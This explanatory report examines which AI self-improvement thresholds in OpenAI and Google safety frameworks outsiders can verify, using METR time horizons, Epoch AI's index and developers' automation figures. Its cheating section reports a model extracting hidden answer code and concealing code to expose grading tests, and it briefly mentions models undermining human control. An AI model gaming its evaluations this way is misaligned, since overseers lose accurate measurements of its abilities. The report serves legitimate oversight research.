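# Which AI self-improvement thresholds outside observers can verify

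## Self-improvement thresholds and what it takes to check one from outside

A self-improvement threshold is a stated level of AI capability, or of AI's effect on AI research, past which AI would substantially speed up its own development. Companies that build the most advanced AI put such thresholds in their safety policies, and forecasters use them as milestones toward much more powerful systems. The most extreme threshold is recursive self-improvement, which Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defined as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

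A threshold can trigger a safeguard or a law only if someone can tell that a model has crossed it. Under its policy, OpenAI would halt further development at its upper self-improvement level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google recommends stricter security at each of its own levels, and a legislature could require companies to report when a model reaches any of these levels. But the people most able to notice that a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that would face the consequences. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warned that AI research could speed up enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. Their report came from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with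 company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters.

### How companies make a frontier model, and where AI helps

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Work on one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Computing power is scarce, so much of the work is deciding which ideas to test. Someone then writes the code for an experiment, collects or generates the data, and watches for failures while the experiment runs, often across many machines. Staff analyse the results, and the changes that helped go into a large training run. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards the good attempts. The developer then evaluates the model's abilities and safety, and uses the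 results to develop the next round of ideas.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research part of this cycle into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Toner and colleagues divide it by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, while research engineers write code, fix bugs, keep experiments running and build datasets.

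AI contributed mainly to the engineers' work. At the 2025 workshop, a machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours by hand. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models. Models also grade other models' answers and filter training data on a huge scale, work that once needed human judgment. There was less early evidence that AI could help choose research ideas, though Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

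Those accounts are already out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI's researchers often had several coding agents writing code and running experiments at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own.) People still set the priorities and assessed the results. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee who described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with humans directing the experiments.

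Speeding up one stage of a project does not speed up the whole project by the same amount. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Uplift and the acceleration factor are therefore not interchangeable. Uplift is how many times more productive AI makes a researcher or engineer. The acceleration factor is the current pace of capability progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. A company whose programmers get a very large uplift may have a modest acceleration factor because its experiments are still limited by the available chips.

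### Four families of threshold

The simplest thresholds are defined by what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI system that can do all the coding at a leading AI project, replacing its entire coding staff. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can automate all of AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete. After that comes a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the project's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the project's median one. The remaining milestones extend beyond AI research, first to systems at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then to superintelligence in all areas. These milestones all concern ability, so a company could have an automated coder and still employ all its programmers.

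Other thresholds compare AI with a company's research staff. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. A system that matched a team's output at ten times its budget would not qualify. "Any" most naturally means every such team, which is a much higher bar than a single team. This threshold also concerns what AI can do, so a model could reach it without anyone leaving Google. OpenAI has a related public goal, quoted by Toner and colleagues, of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes building an automated researcher in the first of the company's three main goals, together with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

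Pace thresholds are based on how fast models improve, regardless of who does the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most exact one. A model crosses it by causing a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must also be able to sustain that pace, an acceleration factor of five, for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

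The last family concerns feedback strong enough to sustain itself. Toner and colleagues call it compounding acceleration, in which "AI-driven improvements to AI technologies would build on themselves" and capabilities grow extremely fast. Their description has no number in it, but a standard simple model supplies one; Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it in a 2025 analysis of this loop. Write *S* for the quality of AI software and *R* for all the research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that every doubling of *R* brings *r* doublings of *S*. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month rises in proportion to *S*. Everything then depends on *r*:

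- If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of *S* takes less time than the one before, and progress speeds up without further help.
- If *r* equals 1, the doublings keep a steady rhythm.
- If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though no human is involved any more.

A company could pass a threshold of pace and never reach this one. Automating its researchers might raise progress to five times the 2024 rate, only for the rate to fall back as good ideas become harder to find. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether a company is more likely to fall back like this or to reach the threshold. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement soon, because each side interprets the same data using different assumptions about how AI research works.

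### The levels at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google each have more than one self-improvement level. The table shortens the wording of version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 15, 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's (April 17, 2026), which governs models from its Google DeepMind laboratory.

| Level | What counts as reaching it | Compared with | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
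| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | No baseline given | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A generational improvement in one-fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The same halt |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster | "Historical rates" | Security level 3 |
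| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do the work of any Google team focused on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | The team and its cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

OpenAI's High level fits none of the four families neatly. It describes uplift, so to apply it someone must judge how much an imaginary assistant would have helped a researcher two years ago. Meeting either of the two Critical indicators is enough to reach the Critical level. The lagging indicator can be met only well after the change it is meant to reveal. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations of models by the time it could declare the condition met, more than a year's worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The leading indicator is meant to trigger earlier, but its key term, "superhuman research-scientist", is undefined. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement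 is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, argues that models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI should state its criterion if the term means something more.

OpenAI may change its wording. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, citing a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, early signs that a coming model called Astra had dangerous hacking abilities, and rapid progress in its internal research. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, covers how the company contains, tests and monitors models from research through release. As of early December 2026,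 the self-improvement levels from April 2025 still appear to stand.

Google's acceleration level has no number. A reader who wanted to apply it would have to decide what "substantially" means and which historical period to use, whereas Anthropic has tied its own threshold to a doubling of the pace of progress. For most dangers, a developer has to allow for outsiders who might work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. Google does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, so for these two levels it may rely on information about its own progress as well as on tests of the model. This is a sensible way to measure, but it means that some of the most relevant evidence is in Google's internal records.

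Reaching a level does not oblige Google to tell the public. If a model that has reached one poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities and may consider telling other organisations.

### Who could check

Claims that a threshold has been crossed fall into three grades. A claim is *publicly checkable* if anyone can test it with released models or public records. It is *checkable with access* if outsiders can test it only when the developer gives them access to internal data, models or staff. A *reported-only* claim is one that the developer states but nobody outside can test.

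A claim's grade can change when a model is released. While the model is only deployed internally, meaning that only the developer's staff and systems use it, a claim about its coding ability is checkable with access at best. The claim becomes publicly checkable on the day of release, so the public must wait at least as long as the release lag, the time between a model's general use inside the developer and its public release. A release makes less difference to whether the public can check a claim about pace. Anyone can note when OpenAI releases models, but the calendar time in OpenAI's lagging indicator includes internal work whose start the public does not see, and release dates also reflect safety reviews and commercial timing.

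An outsider must also establish what caused a speed-up, because OpenAI and Google both count one only if the AI system brought it about. Suppose a company buys five times as many chips, hires the best people from a rival, and then improves its models twice as fast as before. An outsider with a perfect record of model quality would see the doubling but not know how much of it was due to AI. To separate the causes, an investigator needs to know how the company used its chips and what its staff and its AI agents each did.

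Both companies make the formal decision internally. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. In OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only tracked risk category without an outside evaluator, as noted in the forum critique. Biology and cybersecurity each had at least two, including the US government's AI testing centre. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes parts of Google's update but finds that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

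### Confirming a crossing and ruling one out

An outsider needs different evidence to show that a company has crossed a threshold than to show that it has not. Suppose the threshold is a model completing 90 percent of a published set of week-long programming tasks, and an invented company, Larch, releases a model in March. A university group runs the tasks, and the model completes 93 percent of them. Unless the solutions had leaked into the training data, the group has confirmed that Larch crossed the threshold by March.

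Now suppose the model that Larch sells scores 60 percent. The group learns nothing from this about the newer model that Larch's engineers have been using since January, which scores 95 percent. If the group announces that Larch remains below the threshold, it will be wrong, and no test available to it would have revealed the mistake.

Larch has crossed the threshold if at least one of its models has the capability, so one example is enough to confirm it, while ruling it out requires examining every model, including those the public cannot use. Even then, a low score may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools, too little computing time or clumsy instructions. For this reason, Google tries to test its models with the kind of added software and computing power that users are likely to bring. Confirmation is also difficult, because passing a test may not show that a model has reached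 the threshold. A model that completes 93 percent of a set of programming tasks may still be unable to replace a company's coding staff.

Developers with full access to their own models run into the same difficulty. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a separate category in the same framework. It tightened its monitoring because of that doubt alone. On September 1, after more tests, the company concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. For more than three weeks, even OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed it. Hacking is also easier to test, because a tester can watch whether a model breaks into a system, while superhuman research ability has no comparably clear test.

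The episode also points to two ways to write a threshold. A safeguard can start when someone shows that a model has crossed the threshold, or when nobody can show that it has not. Google uses the second, more cautious wording for a different danger, a model's ability to evade oversight. That level applies when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Neither Google nor OpenAI words its self-improvement levels this way. Google does set alert thresholds to warn that a model may be getting close, and OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that the company may act on doubt even where its text calls for a finding. But an outsider who holds either company to its written wording has to show that a model crossed the threshold.

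An outsider without access has four kinds of evidence. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks on which anyone can score a released model, and they are most relevant to capability thresholds. Developers also publish reports about themselves, covering things like the share of their code that AI writes or how much faster their models are improving. Research output is finished work that others can inspect, such as a mathematical proof or a more efficient way to train a model. Hiring evidence includes headcounts, job advertisements and the split of spending between people and computers. If research staff are being replaced, it should eventually be visible there. Chan and colleagues, who work with the research organisation GovAI, have proposed a longer list of metrics, many of which only the companies could collect.

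## Public benchmarks and the length of tasks AI can finish

Any outsider can score a released model on a public benchmark, but benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, an exam that ranges from genetics to international law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and they can hardly go higher because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

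A threshold may need to last longer than that. Scores on different benchmarks also have no common unit, so nobody can say how much harder it is to score 45 percent on a new exam than 90 percent on MMLU. Two research groups have built measures that avoid both problems, at least for a while. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score.

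### From human working time to a time horizon

METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The model may work for much less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If three programmers need two, four and eight hours,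 the task counts as four hours long.

METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Automatic checks score the results, and staff review any runs that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The logarithm makes every doubling of task length an equal step, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

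Suppose that an invented model's results fit a curve on which the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The data determine both *h* and *b*, and here *b* is 1. A smaller *b* gives a flatter curve and puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one.

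A model with a four-hour horizon may succeed every time on some four-hour tasks and fail every time on others. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them, so four hours is closer to half a day's work for a new hire or freelancer than for an experienced employee.

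### The estimates in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. The table lists two of those models and three later ones. METR calculates the intervals by repeating the calculation on random resamples of its tasks and runs.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
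| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026. When it added the result to its website in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It updated its task suite again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months over the longer run. These figures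 therefore give no sign that progress in released models sped up again in 2026, although METR changed the tasks in between.

The intervals are wide. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower one, a gap that would take almost 16 months to cross at the pace METR measured for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. The measured trend also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Before METR enlarged it, the estimated doubling time for the same period was 165 days. The revision cut one GPT-4 estimate by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the increase between them steeper. A statistical correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

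The choice of success rate can also affect whether progress appears to be accelerating. METR first put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 hours, somewhat above the previous trend. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the same model's horizon at 80 percent reliability was about one hour, which was on the trend or slightly below it.

### Where the tasks run out

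The longest tasks in the suite that METR used for most of 2026 take people about 30 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five that take 16 hours or more. Suppose two models have 50% horizons of 64 and 256 hours, and their odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the example above. The first would succeed on a 16-hour task 80% of the time and the second 94%. If each attempted five such tasks once, the first would complete 4.0 on average and the second 4.7. The first would have a one-in-three chance of completing all five, so even a perfect result would not show which model METR had tested.

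An estimate near the top of the suite therefore becomes a lower bound. The model's successes show that its horizon is at least that long, but only failures on harder tasks could show where it ends. A single task can also change such an estimate a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the original 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight hours or to twenty.

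METR's test supports the claim that Mythos Preview crossed a threshold of eight hours at 50 percent reliability, because the interval's lower limit is just above eight hours. The test could neither confirm nor rule out that the model crossed a threshold of 160 hours, or four working weeks. That threshold is above the interval's upper limit of 55 hours, but METR had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the upper limit depends on extending the fitted curve into a range where METR had no observations.

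The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It would also take a month of full-time work, which people with jobs may not be able to spare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has therefore often estimated human times instead of measuring them. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, it had timed people on only five.

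A deeper difficulty, which Cotra (2026) raises in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is that long projects may be easier to divide than short ones. A person debugging one failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, while a team can split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel. If most long projects can be divided into shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Still, the possibility makes it unclear how much more a model has to improve after its horizon reaches a few weeks, and so where to set a threshold on this scale.

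METR published its own account of the problem on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on tests of public models and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, though the times humans would need to complete them are again estimates.

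### When the model cheats

Strong models also take shortcuts. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its January suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

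METR normally counts such runs as failures, and doing so gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because too few informative long tasks remained. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The best-known public measure of AI's ability to do long tasks had produced no usable result, but METR still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, evidence that the public could only partly see.

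### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capabilities index deals with saturation differently. It links 41 benchmarks, so that new ones can replace saturated ones. The method relies on models that have taken several of them. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an easy test, model B scores 97 percent on it and 30 percent on a hard one, and model C takes only the hard test and scores 60 percent. B's two results show roughly how much harder the second test is. This places C above B and B above A, although A and C never took the same test.

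The calculation does this for all the models and benchmarks at once. Each model gets one number for ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness. The expected score is an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty, and the calculation finds the numbers that best fit the real scores. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in ability brings a large gain in score, so Epoch AI expects that benchmark to saturate quickly. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, and only the differences between models are meaningful.

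If leading models gain points faster than before, the index rises more steeply. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this in April on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. It also filled in the days between releases, because otherwise a company that releases models more often can seem to be improving faster.

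Two straight lines fit three of the measures best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Progress among reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training, though Epoch AI also had less data for it.

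So a public index can show that the pace has changed, but not why. The change was as large as a self-improvement threshold might require, yet Epoch AI linked it to reasoning models, with more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. Anyone who took the doubled slope as proof that AI was speeding up its own development would have been wrong. Todd lists similar possible explanations for the strong results of Mythos Preview, including chance and an unusually large training run, and finds both more plausible than a feedback loop. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the index, which could also have causes other than self-improvement.

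*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues against reading slopes at all, because benchmark scores may rank models correctly without measuring the distances between them. If three models released a year apart are rated 10, 20 and 30, progress is steady. Squaring the ratings gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress accelerate, so any claim about pace depends on choosing the right scale.

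The objection has merit for time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a model rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models covered most of the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so part of their rapid gain may be an artefact of the scale. The scale is unlikely to explain all of it, because Epoch AI's index also turned upward in 2024.

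### Open tests and leaked answers

Fithian could do this work because METR publishes its data and analysis code. Epoch AI also publishes the code for its index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. This openness is the best argument for using benchmarks as evidence, because an outsider who doubts a figure can recalculate it, try other assumptions, or run the next model on the same tasks and get a comparable result.

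However, once a benchmark's tasks and solutions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, and that flaws in the test's design limited it further. METR keeps some of its tasks private to prevent such leaks. This makes its results more trustworthy in that respect but harder to reproduce, since outsiders can check METR's calculations but cannot repeat every run.

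Delays are a further limit. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and more than a month passed between its test of Mythos Preview and publication of the results. It does not promise to cover every important release. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. When a company uses a model internally before releasing it, the public has to wait for the release and then for the testing.

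### Passing the tests and doing the job

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The AI writes a change to the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such a grader can fail a correct solution because developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. METR looked for the opposite error, in which the grader passes work that a project would refuse.

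For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. Because such judgments vary this much, METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68 percent, so a model with a raw rate of 34 percent would score 50 percent.

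Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the maintainers scored models 24 percentage points lower than the grader did. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's, but this result weakened when METR looked only at models that had been the best at their release.

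The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because each model had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults, and the newest models may also do better. Still, the result matters for thresholds such as AI doing all of a laboratory's coding. Anyone who took the benchmark score as the share of programming work that AI could finish would have announced too early that such a threshold had been crossed.

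Research is harder to test cleanly than programming. In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job that its own researchers do, and had staff judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised coverage in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to choosing a research direction than programming is, but their scores depend on the opinions of a few experts, and another group could reasonably grade the same work differently.

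Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from that work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two held the top places on its capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths from OpenAI's internal work with time horizons extrapolated from the index. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long. The extrapolation may account for part of that difference, but the difference is too large for anyone to treat a time horizon as the length of job a laboratory can hand over to AI.

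METR is piloting a measure that does not need ever-longer tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program, which adapts a trained model to a new use, run faster. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Outsiders could repeat such an experiment with each new release. The experiment measures uplift relative to an older model on one task, so it cannot by itself give a company's acceleration factor.

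## What developers report about AI's share of their own work

A public benchmark measures what a released model can do. To learn how much work AI does inside the company that built it, the public relies on numbers the company chooses to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI published many such numbers in 2026.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covered code, experiments and staff opinion. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers work with agents, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much research its model Claude leads. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compared the hours worked by the company's agents and employees. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*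 reported that a securities filing updated Anthropic's code figures the same month.

| Published | Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines of code merged into production in May that the company can attribute to Claude |
| June | Anthropic | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter, compared with 2024 |
| June | Anthropic | About 52 times | How much faster Claude Mythos Preview made one piece of training code run |
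| June | Anthropic | About 4 times | Research staff's median estimate, in March, of their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI |
| September | OpenAI | 3.1 to 1 | Agents' running time compared with human working time in the research organisation, mid-August |
| September | Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that Claude led in August, up from under 1% in February |
| October | Anthropic | 6 to 1 | Hours of interactive agents compared with employees' hours, August |
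| October | Anthropic | Over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote in September |
| October | Anthropic | Over 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter, compared with 2024 |

Nobody outside the companies can recalculate these figures, so all of them are reported but not independently verified. Most came out only one to three months after the work they describe, and they include work by models that the public could not use at the time.

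### Code, and who wrote it

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into the codebase its engineers share. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was a low single-digit percentage. Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders had earlier put the share at 90 percent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

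The October figure of over 90 percent may therefore reflect a real increase since May, a broader definition of code, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which, but they can check whether the figures are consistent. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent was still about 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be typing more of it than before, so much of the remainder was probably not written by a person, as we would expect if Anthropic's explanation is right.

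If the June report is accurate, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by May at the latest, which passes one simple threshold. Anthropic had not shown that it could do without its programmers, as the AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder requires. Engineers still set the goals and review the results, and Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck. AI's share of code also becomes less informative as it approaches 100 percent. From 90 percent, it can rise only 10 more points, however much the remaining human work shrinks or grows in importance.

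The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

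The multiple depends on how slow the starting code was. If an engineer had already made that code 13 times faster, an equally good final version would have counted as a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the number as a speed-up in real training and recommends using it to compare models with each other. Such a comparison shows a very large gain in eleven months on one narrow kind of work, in which the model is given its goal and a program can measure success. Anyone could repeat the test on a released model if Anthropic published the starting code.

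### An index of who leads the research

Anthropic's automation index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude led under human supervision, including work other than coding. Most of the ratings come from Anthropic's own models.

Anyone making an index of this kind has to divide the work into pieces, decide how much each piece counts, and judge who led it. The weights can matter more than the judgments. For example, in one week a team might make one decision about what to train next and run 99 routine experiments. If a person makes the decision and Claude runs the experiments, Claude leads 99 percent of the work if every task counts equally, but half if the decision counts as much as all the experiments together.

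The rating model can also misjudge who led the work. If Claude led 10 percent of the work in August, and the rating model wrongly credited it with 18 percent of the work that people led, the index would be about 26 percent. But the same bias would have produced a figure of at least 18 percent in February, even if Claude had led nothing then. The February figure was under 1 percent, so a constant bias in Claude's favour cannot explain the rise.

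A bias that grew over those six months could explain some of the increase. As agents take on more work, they also write more of the notes, messages and summaries that describe it. A model that rates the work from written records would have these as evidence, but no record of a decision two researchers made over lunch. Switching rating models partway through could have a similar effect, unless the company re-rated the earlier months.

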